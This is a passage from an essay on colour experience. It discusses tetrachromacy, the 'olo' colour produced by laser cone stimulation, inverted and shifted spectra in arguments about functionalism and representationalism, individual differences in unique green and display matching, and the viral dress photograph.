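In a second test, nine of the carriers rated how different 15 painted discs looked. The researchers had mixed the paints from two sets of pigments so that some discs should look alike to trichromats but different to someone with the altered cone. A computer program turned each person's ratings into a map, with similar discs close together. The extra dimension appeared in the maps of four carriers, including cDa29, and in none of the 16 controls' maps. But the other three carriers had made errors in the earlier test with lights. Tetrachromatic vision is therefore much rarer than having four cone types.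 Jordan and colleagues could not fully explain why cDa29 had it. Another carrier with similarly well-separated cones performed normally.

Neither test shows what cDa29's colors look like to her. The researchers asked her whether the lights looked patchy, and she said no, but they did not report asking how the colors looked. According to Discover, she can't describe how her color vision differs from other people's, just as they couldn't describe red to someone who has never seen it. She might see finer shades of familiar colors, or she might see a new color, as Fred does.

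In *What is it like to be a tetrachromat?*, Newall (2025) argues that the color cDa29 sees in the pure orange light must be one that trichromats never see. As the proportion of red to green changes, the mixtures run smoothly from red through orange and yellow to green, so they include every orange. But for cDa29, the pure orange light matches none of them.

Refusing every match doesn't show that cDa29 sees a new color, because familiar colors also differ in ways other than hue. A pinkish orange is familiar, for example, even though it isn't on the line from red to yellow. The mixtures might look a little pinker or paler to cDa29 than the pure light does. In an earlier study by Jordan and Mollon, a woman who also refused every match complained that the mixture looked "rather pink" when she added more red.

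A better argument for Newall's conclusion is based on the number of dimensions in which colors vary. Ordinary colors vary in hue, saturation and brightness. If cDa29's colors vary in four independent ways, they can't all be ordinary colors, because fitting them into a three-dimensional space would put some that look different to her in the same place or some very similar ones far apart. The test with lights does not show four dimensions by itself, because S cones hardly respond to light in the range tested. In that range, an ordinary viewer has two cone signals and cDa29 has three. Her S cones presumably work normally elsewhere, which would give her four. She may well have experiences that no trichromat has, though the extra dimension need not be a new hue as different from the others as yellow is from blue.

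Other women with the right genes describe their colors in ordinary words. The painter Concetta Antico sees lilacs, violets and emeralds where other people see gray, and the writer Maureen Seaberg says she could see forty shades of green in one blade of grass. These descriptions suggest finer shades rather than new colors. Newall replies that the women learned color words from the same objects as everyone else, so "orange" may be their name for a color trichromats have never seen. He could be right, since Locke's two men both call the violet blue even though it looks different to each of them. But then the women's descriptions can't settle whether they see new colors, and Newall can't use their complaints about clashing clothes as evidence that they do.

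### Olo

Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) produced an unusual color in people with ordinary eyes (*Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*). Any natural light that stimulates M cones also stimulates S cones, L cones or both, because their sensitivities overlap. To try to stimulate M cones alone, the researchers mapped the cones in a small patch of each person's retina, tracked the eye's movements and aimed tiny doses of laser light at the M cones. According to NZ Optics' *Olo, olo, olo* (2025), the system can target up to 1,000 cells.

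OT's *Hello, olo* (2025) reports that five people with normal color vision described the color they saw as "blue-green of unprecedented saturation". The researchers named it olo, after the code 010, which means that only the M cones, the middle of the three cone types, are on. They did not fully isolate the M cones, and they claim only a partial expansion of the range of colors people can see.

The participants also compared olo with light of a single wavelength, which is the most saturated light we normally see. They had to dilute olo with white light before it matched the nearest single-wavelength blue-green, so undiluted olo must be more saturated than any natural light of that hue. When the researchers deliberately made the laser miss its targets, olo disappeared and the participants saw the laser's ordinary color.

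This is good evidence, although there were only five participants, three of whom co-wrote the paper. The matches still depend on the participants' reports, but a match is much easier to check than a description. Someone merely excited by the idea of a new color would have no particular reason to add the right amount of white.

Whether olo is a new color depends on how different a shade must be to count as one. NZ Optics calls it both "completely new" and a vivid blue-green. The vision scientist John Barbur, who worked on the 2012 study of pooled cone signals, told *The Guardian* that it was not a new color but a more saturated green. They don't disagree about what the participants saw. Olo is new if every shade that people can distinguish counts as a color, but not by Fred's standard. His red₁ and red₂ differ as much as yellow and blue, whereas olo is recognizably a kind of blue-green.

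Olo is also much easier to locate among familiar colors than cDa29's oranges or the Martian colors are. David Hume thought that someone who had seen many shades of blue could work out what a missing one would look like. Olo lies beyond the end of a series rather than in a gap, but we can imagine a row of blue-greens, each purer than the last, and think of olo as the next one. We may not learn exactly what olo looks like this way, but we learn far more than we could from Fred.

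### Physicalist replies to the argument about Fred

Some physicalists deny step 2 and say that anyone who knew all the physical facts could work out what Fred's color is like. Newall notes that the philosopher Evan Thompson thinks this may be possible for new colors. Olo provides a little support, because the researchers could predict from what they knew about cones that it would be outside the normal range. But Ren Ng, a researcher and participant, said that they hadn't known what the brain would do with the signal. No one is close to knowing every physical fact about the brain, though, and our strong impression that complete knowledge would leave us ignorant of red₁ may only show that we can't imagine having that knowledge.

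A person could learn a great deal about red₁ from its relations to other colors, such as whether it can be mixed with blue and which color it resembles most. Ratings like those of the painted discs could reveal this similarity structure to people who cannot see the color. If a color's character is only its place in such a structure, then we could in principle know all about red₁, whereas Jackson's original argument requires that its character include something more.

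Another reply, due to Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis, is that people who acquired Fred's visual system would gain abilities but learn no new facts. They could recognize, remember and imagine red₁. Someone can know all about how a bicycle works and still be unable to ride one, and few people would call this a problem for physicalism. The reply fits Fred quite well, because the most obvious change after the operation would be that people could sort tomatoes as he does.

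The ability reply seems to leave something out, though. Jackson doesn't say whether one or both of Fred's reds are new. Perhaps red₁ is the red that all ripe tomatoes have for us, and only red₂ is new. Two of Fred's friends might bet on this before the operation. Afterwards they could look at the tomatoes, remember how tomatoes used to look and see who had won. Who won would seem to be a matter of fact, not of ability. A defender of the ability reply can answer that, with complete physical knowledge, the friends would already have known who would win, because they would have known whether red₁ tomatoes affect Fred's brain as all ripe tomatoes affected theirs. The early Jackson could hardly object, since he thought that events in the brain cause qualia. So the bet does not refute the ability reply, but a physicalist who uses that reply still has to explain why it seems to people that they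 find out what red₂ is like.

According to a third reply, Fred's friends do find something out, but this doesn't require a new fact. Someone can know that there is water in a glass without knowing that there is H₂O in it, even though water is H₂O. Similarly, the friends might have known all about a certain state of Fred's brain from textbooks. Once they are in that state themselves, they can think of it in a new way, as *this* experience. Step 3 would then be a mistake, because the friends would have learned an old fact under a new description.

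This is the most attractive of the replies, since it doesn't require us to deny that the friends were ignorant before the operation or that they learned something after it. But Jackson insisted that the friends didn't know about a property of Fred's experience. The physicalist has to say that they had known about this property all along, in physical terms, and explain why it seems so different when they have the experience themselves.

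The operation may one day be possible. Gene therapy has given two color-blind squirrel monkeys a third cone type, which they began to use after about five months, and Newall suggests that similar treatment could give an adult human a fourth. The patient could then compare her new colors with the ones she remembers. If she said she had never known what the new colors would be like, her report would be evidence that they were new, but not that physicalism was false. Most physicalists would expect her to say this, and they would still disagree with the early Jackson about whether she had learned a new fact.

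## Pseudonormal vision, a possible real inversion of red and green

Unlike the case of Fred, who sees a color that nobody else can see, the inverted spectrum involves only familiar colors that have been swapped. Suppose ripe tomatoes look to a man called Carl the way cucumbers look to Ben, and cucumbers look to Carl the way tomatoes look to Ben. Like the two men in Locke's story of the violet and the marigold, Carl and Ben learned their color words from the same objects, so both call tomatoes red. Philosophers usually treat Carl as imaginary, but the genetics of color blindness once led vision scientists to predict that men like him exist.

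### The argument against functionalism

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ned Block and Jerry Fodor were the first to turn the inverted spectrum against functionalism, in 1972. Their argument is short:

1. If functionalism is true of experience, two people whose mental states match in every functional role have the same qualia.
2. Two people could match in every functional role although red things look to one of them as green things look to the other.
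3. So functionalism is not true of experience.

Premise 1 only states what functionalism implies, so the dispute is about premise 2, which is a stronger claim than Locke's. Carl and Ben must match in more than what they say and do, because functional roles include effects on other mental states. If tomatoes made Carl a little calmer than they make Ben, or reminded him of lawns, the two men's experiences would have different functional roles.

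Block and Fodor defended premise 2 on the ground that the case is conceptually coherent. But something can be coherently described and still be impossible. Before chemists investigated gold, people could coherently suppose that its atomic number was 78, yet nothing with that atomic number could be gold. And if coherence were enough, the argument wouldn't need colors, because it could use a functional duplicate of Ben who has no experiences at all (philosophers call this a zombie). The inverted spectrum would be more useful than the zombie if biology allowed it, because the argument would no longer rest on what people can imagine.

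### Men with exchanged pigments

The biological case depends on how the eye tells red from green. L cones respond to longer wavelengths than M cones because they contain a different pigment. Peter Ross's *Color Science and Spectrum Inversion* (1999) summarizes the standard theory, in which a red-green channel in the visual system subtracts the M cones' output from the L cones' output. A positive result codes for red and a negative one for green. A cone's output varies with the logarithm of the light it absorbs, so the difference between the two outputs reflects the ratio of the amounts absorbed.

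Suppose that L pigment absorbs twice as much light from a tomato as M pigment does, and half as much from a cucumber. Ben's red-green signal is then log 2 for the tomato and −log 2 for the cucumber.

In protanopia, one form of red-green blindness, the L cones contain M pigment, and in deuteranopia, another form, the M cones contain L pigment. In both conditions the two types of cone absorb equal amounts of any light. The ratio is therefore always 1, so the signal, which is the log of that ratio, is zero, and the person can't tell red from green. The two conditions have different genetic causes, and a man who inherited both would have M pigment in his L cones and L pigment in his M cones.

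| | L cones contain | M cones contain | Signal for a tomato | Signal for a cucumber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | L pigment | M pigment | log 2 | −log 2 |
| Protanopia | M pigment | M pigment | 0 | 0 |
| Deuteranopia | L pigment | L pigment | 0 | 0 |
| Carl | M pigment | L pigment | −log 2 | log 2 |

Carl's red-green signals are as strong as Ben's but have the opposite sign. His yellow-blue channel works as usual because it compares the S cones with the L and M cones combined. So he should be able to make the same distinctions as Ben, but tomatoes put his red-green channel into the state that cucumbers produce in Ben's.

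Vision scientists call this condition pseudonormal vision. Piantanida predicted it in 1974 and estimated that it occurs in 14 of every 10,000 males, according to *Color realism and color science* (Byrne and Hilbert, 2003). Robert Boynton wrote in a 1979 textbook that such people should have normal color vision with the sensations of red and green reversed, which would be "difficult, if not impossible, to prove". According to Ross, in *Spectrum Inversion*, nobody has identified such a person. Ordinary color vision tests would not pick Carl out, and even a list of his pigments would show the usual three.

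### Nida-Rümelin's constraint

Martine Nida-Rümelin wrote *Pseudonormal Vision* (1996) for philosophers, most of whom had not heard of this prediction and many of whom thought the description of a man like Carl was incoherent. She proposed that if color scientists accept or seriously consider a hypothesis, a philosophical theory should not imply that it is incoherent, impossible to state or false. She considered breaking this constraint a serious objection to a theory, but not a refutation.

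Functionalism seems to violate this principle. If Carl matches Ben in functional role, a functionalist has to say that tomatoes look the same to both men, whatever biologists discover about Carl's eyes. The objection works even if no one like Carl exists, as long as scientists take the possibility seriously.

The constraint is a reasonable reply to philosophers who call the case incoherent, because Boynton evidently knew what he meant. But it is too strong, because it also forbids theories to imply that a hypothesis is false. Scientists often seriously consider rival hypotheses that can't all be true, so any substantial theory of color will conflict with some of them.

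Ross makes a different objection. The hypothesis that men like Carl exist combines a biological claim about pigments with the claim that exchanging them makes tomatoes look green. The second claim assumes what Ross calls phenomenal internalism, the view that physical processes inside a person determine what that person's experience is like. Externalists such as Dretske and Tye deny this. They can say that a positive signal codes for red in Ben and a negative one codes for red in Carl, much as a light switch may be on when it is up in one house and down in another.

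Nida-Rümelin had anticipated this reply. If it were right, the same brain state would go with an experience of red in one man and of green in the other. She found that mysterious, because the only difference would be in the light that caused the state, and the brain has no access to that. When Ross objected that she was simply assuming internalism, she answered that he needed to offer an alternative theory of color vision. In a second reply, also from 1999, Ross pointed out that externalists can use the same theory of the red-green channel as everyone else and disagree only about what it implies for experience.

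Ross is right that internalism needs an argument. But a functionalist can answer Nida-Rümelin without being an externalist, because Ben and Carl differ in more than what causes their signals. A positive signal leads Ben to say "red" and think of tomatoes, while it leads Carl to say "green" and think of cucumbers. These differences are inside the brain, but they help less when Carl is a baby, since he hasn't yet learned any words or formed many such associations. A functionalist who relied on them alone might have to say that tomatoes gradually change color for Carl as he grows up, which is hard to believe.

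### Whether the wiring follows the pigment

Byrne and Hilbert doubt that Carl's colors would be inverted even if internalism is true. They first point out that he would be very rare. His rarity doesn't affect the argument against functionalism, which needs only one possible case, but it matters to Ben, who assumes that tomatoes look to other people as they look to him. If Piantanida's estimate were right and all men like Carl saw inverted colors, Ben would be wrong about 1 man in 700, a much smaller error than philosophers worried about inverted spectra usually have in mind.

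Byrne and Hilbert's other objections are about wiring. The prediction assumes that when L pigment ends up in an M cone, the rest of the visual system still processes the cone's signals as M-cone signals. They see no reason to suppose this, since the connections might switch along with the pigments. They also cite evidence that the retina's red-green circuitry develops without regard to which pigment a cone contains. They conclude that a man like Carl would just have normal vision.

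If the retina connects L cones and M cones in the same way, Carl's colors should not be reversed. The prediction of reversal requires the two types to differ in something besides their pigment, such as where their signals go. Without such a difference, a cone that contains M pigment is simply an M cone, and no pigment can be in the wrong cone. Ben's visual system would then have to sort the signals later, by how the cones respond to light. Carl's would do the same, and his later wiring would follow the pigment.

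Konstantakopoulou and colleagues' results from women with an altered cone type give some support to this kind of sorting. They found pooling, as we would expect if a signal's destination depends on the light the cone absorbs. This is only indirect evidence about Carl, because none of these women had swapped pigments.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that actual inversions of this kind now seem unlikely, which seems right for exchanged pigments. But the wiring evidence does not rule out that some people are inverted. If the visual system sorts cone signals into two groups, something must determine which group produces the experience of red. If the pigment determines this, the same group should produce it in everyone with normal pigments. If chance plays a part, some people with ordinary genes might be inverted. This is speculation, but studies of the retina alone can't exclude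 it.

Functionalists also cannot use the wiring evidence as their own reason for saying that Carl sees tomatoes as Ben does. On their view, he would see them that way even if his wiring had not depended on the pigments at all, as long as his experiences had the same roles. Nida-Rümelin's objection therefore keeps some of its force, because it is odd for a theory of experience to imply that the biologists' findings about Carl's wiring could not have mattered.

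Suppose biologists had instead found a man with exchanged pigments and unchanged wiring. The vision scientist Stephen Palmer holds that behavioral methods can reveal how a person's experiences relate to one another but not what the experiences are like. In *Normal, Pseudonormal, and Color-Blind Vision* (1999), Nida-Rümelin agrees with Palmer about what anyone could detect or know for certain, but she argues that scientific knowledge can still justify beliefs about another person's experience. If internalism is true, she seems to be right. Ben's everyday inference relies on the principle that like causes have like effects. By the same principle, if a tomato puts Carl's visual system into the state that a cucumber produces in Ben's, the tomato probably looks to Carl the way a cucumber looks to Ben.

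### A lopsided color space

Even if the wiring didn't change, Carl's inversion might be detectable. Bernard Harrison raised this problem for inverted spectra in the 1960s, and the philosopher C. L. Hardin later developed it with findings from color science. If we arrange colors by hue, lightness and saturation (how vivid they are), they form an irregular solid. A swap of two hues would go unnoticed only if the solid kept the same shape.

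We have already seen that the most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues, which rules out a simple swap of those two. Some ranges of hue also contain more distinguishable shades than others. The Munsell system, a standard way of arranging colors, spaces red, yellow, green, blue and purple equally around a circle. Blue is one step from green but two from red, because purple lies between blue and red. A red-green swap puts the blue-greens where the purples were, so someone with this inversion would have only about half as many shades for the things the rest of us call purple, and should confuse some purples that Ben can tell apart.

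Other irregularities are harder to measure. Dark yellow looks like a different color, brown, whereas dark blue still looks blue. Pale bluish red is pink, which looks more different from vivid bluish red than pale greenish yellow does from vivid greenish yellow. Red strikes people as warm and blue as cool, though this might be partly learned. Some hues, such as red, look pure, while others, such as orange, look like mixtures. *Explaining Colour Phenomenology* lists this difference between pure and mixed hues among the best-known asymmetries. It would expose someone whose colors had shifted from red to orange, but not Carl, because red and green are both pure.

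Palmer thinks that some inversions avoid the objection. If yellow and blue change places, black and white could change places too, which would correct the mismatch in lightness. He considers a red-green swap even better, because vivid reds and greens don't differ much in lightness. According to Ross, Justin Broackes replies that they differ enough for a test to reveal the swap unless black and white are also reversed, and that a reversal of black and white would be detectable too. This last point is convincing, because things look blacker and become harder to see as the light fades, so a person to whom they looked whiter would relate to the dark very differently.

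MacLaury (1999), in *Asymmetry among Hering primaries thwarts the Inverted spectrum argument*, also rejects Palmer's red-green case and suggests that the difference would show in the lightness of the colors people choose. The purest examples of red, green, yellow and blue differ in lightness. If Carl and Ben each chose the best red from an array of Munsell chips, Carl would be looking for what Ben experiences as the best green, so he should choose a chip of a different lightness.

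This assumes that the lopsidedness depends on the experiences rather than on the light. Some of it may come from the pigments, and Carl has the same pigments as Ben, so he might distinguish just as many purples and choose the same chip as the best red. In that case his colors could not be Ben's rearranged, because he would need more shades of blue-green than Ben has. But his colors would still differ from Ben's, and any difference in qualia without a difference in role is enough to refute functionalism.

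If the lopsidedness arises after the cones, Carl should fail such tests, and there is some evidence that part of it does arise there. In *Neural origins of hue asymmetries*, Macyczko, Peterson and colleagues note that hues change faster around yellow than around blue, magenta or green, and that this is not explained by the two cone comparisons made early in the visual system. The researchers suggest that later stages transform the signals, but they regard the source of the asymmetry as uncertain. If the later stages produce the effect and Carl's wiring is unchanged, hues should change fastest for him in a different place. An experimenter could look for that, so Boynton may have been too pessimistic about proving that someone is inverted.

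### Creatures with a symmetrical color space

Many defenders of the inverted spectrum do not think this defeats their argument, because functionalism is supposed to be true of every possible creature that has experiences. Block imagines people much like us who find it as natural to have a special name for light green as we do to have one for light red. If the rest of their color space is also symmetrical, two of them could have color experiences that are inverted relative to each other but play all the same functional roles. He argues that functionalists could hardly accept that these people's experiences are not functional states and still insist that ours are. Sydney Shoemaker suggests a simpler creature that sees only in black, white and gray.

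Block's reply is fair but limited. A quirk of human vision, such as the lightness of yellow, is a poor basis for a theory of what experience is. Shoemaker's example is less successful, because black and white relate differently to light and shadow, and would do so for any creature living in a world with both.

Some philosophers doubt that a suitable creature is possible. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon argue that every possible space of experienced qualities must be asymmetrical. Harrison (1999), in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, argues that nobody can coherently specify two different sets of experiences with the same relations among them. If either claim is true, premise 2 is false for every creature, and functionalists no longer need facts about human color vision. But both claims are much stronger than the observation that human color space is asymmetrical. It is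 hard to see why evolution could not produce an animal with two hues that are equally vivid, equally light and equally rich in shades.

It is harder to say what would make two such animals differ in experience. If they match in every role, a functionalist will say that they have the same experiences, which we have merely described in two ways. To deny this, Block has to appeal to something else, such as a difference in their brains. He and Shoemaker both do, since they think that qualia are physical states of the brain. But functionalists dispute that a difference in the brain can change experience without changing functional role, and an imaginary animal can't settle that dispute. Carl's case was supposed to be better than the zombie argument because it came from genetics, but it has little advantage once it relies on invented creatures too.

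Shoemaker is an exception, since he thinks inverted spectra are coherent but zombies are not. He proposes a compromise in which functional roles settle how a person's experiences resemble and differ from one another, while the brain settles which quale each experience has. Critics such as David Chalmers object that a description of a brain state doesn't explain why it feels one way rather than another. That is a problem for almost any physicalist. Functionalists who accept the compromise face a further one, because they could still explain why orange is more like red than like blue, but would have to give up their account of why tomatoes look to Ben as they do.

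## Pure green, the dress, and differences among people with normal color vision

Differences in how people see color are easy to find, even among those who pass every ordinary test of color vision. Two such people will often disagree about which green is pure, and in 2015 many people online disagreed about the colors of a dress. These differences are smaller than a swap of red and green, which no one has yet found in a man.

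### Finding a person's pure green

Most greens look a little bluish or a little yellowish. Psychologists call a green that looks neither "unique green", and they use the terms unique red, yellow and blue in the same way. To find someone's unique green, an experimenter can show them a spot of light of a single wavelength and ask whether it looks bluish or yellowish. If the person says "bluish", the next light has a longer wavelength, and if they say "yellowish", it has a shorter one. After enough trials, the wavelength settles near one that the person is equally likely to call bluish or yellowish.

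People with normal color vision pick out quite different wavelengths as pure green. The range that philosophers usually cite comes from measurements by Leo Hurvich and colleagues in 1968. It runs from about 490 to 520 nanometers, which is about a tenth of the visible spectrum (roughly 400 to 700 nanometers). Some later studies found a wider range. A light of 505 nanometers would look yellowish to someone whose pure green is at 490 and bluish to someone whose pure green is at 520.

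Emery and Webster (2019), in *Individual differences and their implications for color perception*, report that each person's choices are consistent but differ widely from other people's, so carelessness does not explain the disagreement. In a related task, 26 people rated how much red, green, blue and yellow they saw in each of 36 colors. Their ratings varied more between people than between trials.

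### Displays that match for one person and not for another

People's eyes differ in ways that could affect how they see color. Before light reaches the cones, it passes through the lens and, near the center of the retina, through a yellow substance called macular pigment. Both absorb mostly short-wavelength light, which normally looks blue or violet. The lens becomes denser with age, by about 38% between the ages of 20 and 60 on one estimate. Macular pigment depends partly on diet, and one person's may let through ten times as much light as another's at the wavelength it absorbs most. Common gene variants also shift the wavelengths to which the cones respond best. The ratio of L cones to M cones varies too, from 1:1 to 16:1 among people with normal vision.

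These differences between people's eyes affect which colors they see as matching. A screen shows a tomato by mixing red, green and blue light in proportions that should affect the cones as the tomato's own light would, even though the light is different. A mixture that matches the tomato for one person may not match it for another. Vision scientists call this observer metamerism.

Newer displays make the problem worse because many use narrow bands of wavelengths, so a small difference between two people's eyes can have a large effect. In *Evaluating color consistency between the LCD display and varied wide color gamuts* (2026), 30 people made 9,300 matches between whites on different displays. They disagreed far more on a laser projector, which has narrow bands, than on a conventional LCD, with a Mini-LED screen in between. The participants were about 24 years old, so aging of the lens can't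 explain much of the disagreement.

According to RexMolón's *Por qué vemos colores distintos en la misma pantalla*, another 2026 study began with a dispute at a work meeting. Everyone comparing two cinema projectors agreed that the colors looked the same, except one person in the industry, who saw very different colors. John Frith, a display consultant, took the case to vision researchers at University College London, who found that the dissenter had an unnoticed red-green deficiency. Andy Rider, one of the researchers, has the same condition and learned of it only at about 35, when he joined the university's color vision laboratory. Rider, Frith and Andrew Stockman argue that some modern displays also exaggerate differences between people with normal color vision.

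Failed matches support an unusually strong inference about experience. Suppose two white patches look exactly alike to Jack, but one looks pinker to Jill. If each patch looked the same to Jill as it does to Jack, the two patches would look alike to her too. So at least one patch must look different to Jill than it does to Jack. We can conclude this without knowing what Jack's experience of white is like. We need only assume that comparing two people's experiences makes sense, which, as we saw, some philosophers deny.

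### What the eye does not explain about unique green

The evidence is mixed on whether the lens, the macular pigment and the cones also explain why people choose different pure greens. Some researchers have found that a person's unique green depends on macular pigment and on the ratio of L to M cones. But that ratio seems to make no difference to unique yellow, and Emery and Webster report that the spread of each unique hue doesn't match what ordinary differences in sensitivity would produce. A yellower lens, for instance, should shift several hues together, but a person's unique red doesn't predict their unique yellow, and the two together don't predict which orange they will choose.

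One reason may be that the visual system compensates for the peculiarities of each person's eyes. The light that looks white to a person changes little with age, although the lens yellows. This may happen through adaptation, in which the visual system becomes less sensitive to whatever color dominates the scene. If so, people who live in similar surroundings should come to see colors more alike than the differences between their eyes would suggest. That would help Ben's inference from his own experience to other people's, because a difference in the eye need not produce a matching difference in experience.

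Emery and Webster suggest that people might instead learn each color category separately. The ratings of the 36 colors fit this idea. If everyone's color vision relied on one red-green and one yellow-blue channel, a few underlying differences should account for most of the disagreement between people. But the analysis found about seven, each affecting a narrow range of hues.

If people learn their color categories in this way, unique green becomes weaker evidence of a difference in qualia. A light might look the same to Jack and Jill, but Jill might have learned to call it "bluish" while Jack calls it pure green. Repeating the test wouldn't show whether they see the light differently or only classify it differently, because a habit of classifying colors can be as stable as a way of seeing them. However, learning a category might also change how colors look.

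*Seeing through another's eyes* describes a way to adjust a photograph to an individual's hues, to give an idea of how the same scene looks to different people. Two people looking at different versions should then describe the colors more similarly. But the method could make their descriptions agree just as well if the people differed only in how they use color words.

### Block's argument from normal variation

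Ned Block used differences of this kind to argue against representationalism. In *Jack and Jill have shifted spectra* (1999), he grants that shifted spectra are less dramatic than inverted ones but thinks they can support some of the same conclusions. Shifted spectra have the advantage of being real, but they pose little problem for functionalism, because Jack and Jill give different answers about the same light and so differ in functional role.

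Suppose that a paint chip looks pure green to Jack and slightly bluish to Jill, in the same good light. Drawing on Speaks (2009), in *Intentionalism, spectrum shifts, and the puzzle of true blue*, we can set out Block's argument like this:

1. The chip looks different to Jack and Jill, so their experiences differ in phenomenal character.
2. Neither of them misperceives its color.
3. The chip has a single color, which does not vary from viewer to viewer.
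4. So both experiences represent the chip as having the same color.
5. The two experiences don't differ in anything else they represent.
6. So experiences can differ in character without differing in what they represent, and representationalism is false.

Block defended premise 2 by pointing to differences between groups. When men adjust a mixture of red and green light to match an orange light, women tend to find the mixture too red or too green. Macular pigment varies with age and skin color. Block wrote that treating one group as normal and the others as defective "would be sexism, racism or ageism".

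This charge isn't entirely fair, since nobody thinks it ageist to say that older people hear high notes less well. The groups' experiences may also differ less than their eyes do, since age has little effect on which light looks white. But Block's argument doesn't depend on differences between groups, because people of the same age and sex also disagree about green, and usually nothing about either person suggests that one of them is seeing it wrongly.

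### Whether Jack or Jill is mistaken

Michael Tye, Alex Byrne and David Hilbert reject premise 2. On their view, if the chip is in fact a slightly bluish green, Jill sees its color correctly and Jack doesn't. We may have no way to find out who is right. That is uncomfortable but not absurd, because there are plenty of facts nobody can discover, such as how many hairs Julius Caesar had on his head.

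The amount of error is harder to accept. If pure green is the color of light at 503 nanometers, everyone who chooses 495 or 515 is wrong. The same goes for red, yellow and blue, so nearly everybody must misperceive some colors even in perfect light.

Tye tries to make this less alarming by separating broad colors from exact shades. He says Jack and Jill are both right that the chip is green, and only one of them is wrong about the shade. He thinks such errors are unsurprising because seeing the exact shade correctly would have given our ancestors no advantage. Jonathan Cohen, C. L. Hardin and Brian McLaughlin replied in 2006 that people can disagree about broad colors too. The lights that people choose as unique green overlap somewhat with those they choose as unique blue, so a light that is pure green to one person may be pure blue to another.

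Cohen also asked what could make one person's perception of the shade correct and the other's incorrect. Byrne and Hilbert find this easy to answer. They answer that Jack's experience represents the chip as pure green, Jill's represents it as bluish green, and the chip is bluish green. This explains what it would take for Jill to be right, but not why the chip counts as bluish green when the light it reflects looks bluish to only one of them.

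Tye's own theory makes the problem worse. He holds that a state represents what causes it in optimal conditions. In good light, these chips regularly cause one state in Jack and a slightly different state in Jill. By that standard, both states represent the chips correctly, and neither person is mistaken. Appealing instead to what each state evolved to indicate won't help Tye if seeing the exact shade gave our ancestors no advantage, because natural selection then can't have given Jack's state the function of indicating one exact shade rather than its neighbor.

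### A color for each viewer

Mark Johnston and Cohen would reject premise 3 instead. On Cohen's view, colors are relative to viewers, so the chip can be pure green for Jack and bluish green for Jill, much as one plant can be poisonous to dogs and harmless to goats. Both see the chip correctly but represent different colors, so step 4 no longer follows.

One drawback is that Jack and Jill turn out not to disagree. When he says that the chip is pure green and she says that it isn't, both are right, though each will probably think the other is mistaken. A more serious problem arises for representationalists who hope to explain qualia. If being pure green for Jack just means giving Jack a certain kind of experience, then it is circular to explain what that experience is like by saying that it represents pure green.

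A representationalist could avoid the circle by giving the chip several physical colors. Lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can affect Jack's cones in the same way, and we can group them by that effect without mentioning his experience. Jill's cones group some lights differently. This reply works well for the displays, where Jack and Jill disagree about which lights match. It works less well for pure green if that depends on something other than the eye. Jack and Jill could then group all lights in the same way and differ only in which group looks pure green, so their experiences would seem to track the same physical colors.

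Sydney Shoemaker rejects premise 5, so he can hold that Jack and Jill see the same color and that neither is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a color experience represents a disposition to cause experiences of that same type. The chip is disposed to cause one type of experience in Jack and another in Jill, so their experiences can represent different dispositions even if both also represent the chip's one color.

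Joseph Levine points out that this proposal explains the character of an experience by a property that we can specify only by mentioning experiences with that character. He doesn't consider this circularity vicious, but he concludes that the theory isn't reductive, meaning it doesn't explain qualia in other terms. The proposal is still a form of representationalism, but it gives up the reductive explanation that attracted Tye and Dretske to the view. It is also a little hard to believe that when Jill looks at a paint chip, her experience represents the chip's power to cause experiences as well as its color.

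Speaks raises a difficulty for Block, too. Jill says the chip looks slightly bluish, which suggests her experience represents it as bluish. Jack's experience doesn't, so the two experiences seem to represent the chip as having different colors, contrary to step 4. Block could answer that "looks bluish" describes only what Jill's experience is like. But premise 1 rests on reports like hers, so he would have to trust what she says about her experience while setting aside what she seems to say about the chip.

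The display matches don't help Block much. They make it almost certain that Jack and Jill have different experiences, but Jill's experience also represents a difference between the two patches that Jack's doesn't, and the light from the patches really is different. With unique green, it is easier to believe that Jack and Jill represent the same color, especially if their eyes are alike, but it is less certain that the chip looks different to them, because they might only classify it differently. Block needs a single case in which two people's experiences clearly differ but clearly represent the same color. Color vision varies so much that there may well be one, but measurements of unique green don't establish it by themselves.

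### The dress

In February 2015, a photograph of a blue and black striped dress spread across the internet because people couldn't agree on the dress's colors. Rosa Lafer-Sousa, Katherine Hermann and Bevil Conway surveyed 1,401 people that year. They found that 57% called it blue and black, 30% white and gold, and 11% blue and brown, while 2% gave some other answer.

The usual explanation is that people's visual systems make different assumptions about the lighting. The light a surface sends to the eye depends on both the surface and the lighting. In the photograph, the lighter stripes are pale blue and the darker ones brownish. White cloth in bluish shade could look like the lighter stripes, and so could blue cloth in strong yellowish light. The surroundings normally show what the lighting is, but in this photograph they show very little, so the visual system has to rely on an assumption.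 If it treats the light as bluish, it discounts some of the blue, and the person sees white and gold. If it treats the light as yellowish, the person sees blue and black. None of this is deliberate, and most people didn't know the dress could be seen another way until someone told them.

Lafer-Sousa and her colleagues tested the explanation by putting the dress into scenes with obvious lighting. Most people then saw white and gold in bluish light and blue and black in yellowish light. This is strong evidence that assumptions about lighting can produce the difference, though it doesn't explain why people make different assumptions about the original photograph.

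Pascal Wallisch surveyed more than 13,000 people and reported in 2017 that those who thought the dress was in shadow were much more likely to see it as white and gold. Early risers were also somewhat more likely to see it that way than people who stay up late. Wallisch suggested that early risers spend more of their waking hours in daylight, which is relatively blue, and night owls spend more of theirs under yellowish lamps, so each group assumes the dress is lit by the kind of light it is used to.

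The connection with sleeping habits is intriguing but weak, because the correlation is small and early risers differ from night owls in many other ways. The connection with shadow is much stronger, but it is unclear which causes which. People who see a white dress in a photograph where the cloth is plainly bluish might conclude that it must be in shadow. Their belief about the lighting would then result from the colors they see.

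More recent experiments have cast doubt on whether daylight has such a special role. Daylight varies mainly between bluish and yellowish, as do the colors in the photograph of the dress, but images with other colors can divide people too. Some people see the shoe in a later photograph as pink and white, while others see it as gray and turquoise.

Hirano, Sawayama and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences in color perception with novel color axes*, showed 30 people images of the dress, the shoe and two other objects. They shifted the colors of each image step by step along six lines, such as blue to yellow or green to purple, and found the point at which each person's answer changed, for instance from "blue" to "gray". People differed more about the objects than about plain patches of color, and most of all about the dress and the shoe. They differed a great deal along every line,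 and slightly more along the blue-yellow line of daylight, but only for the dress.

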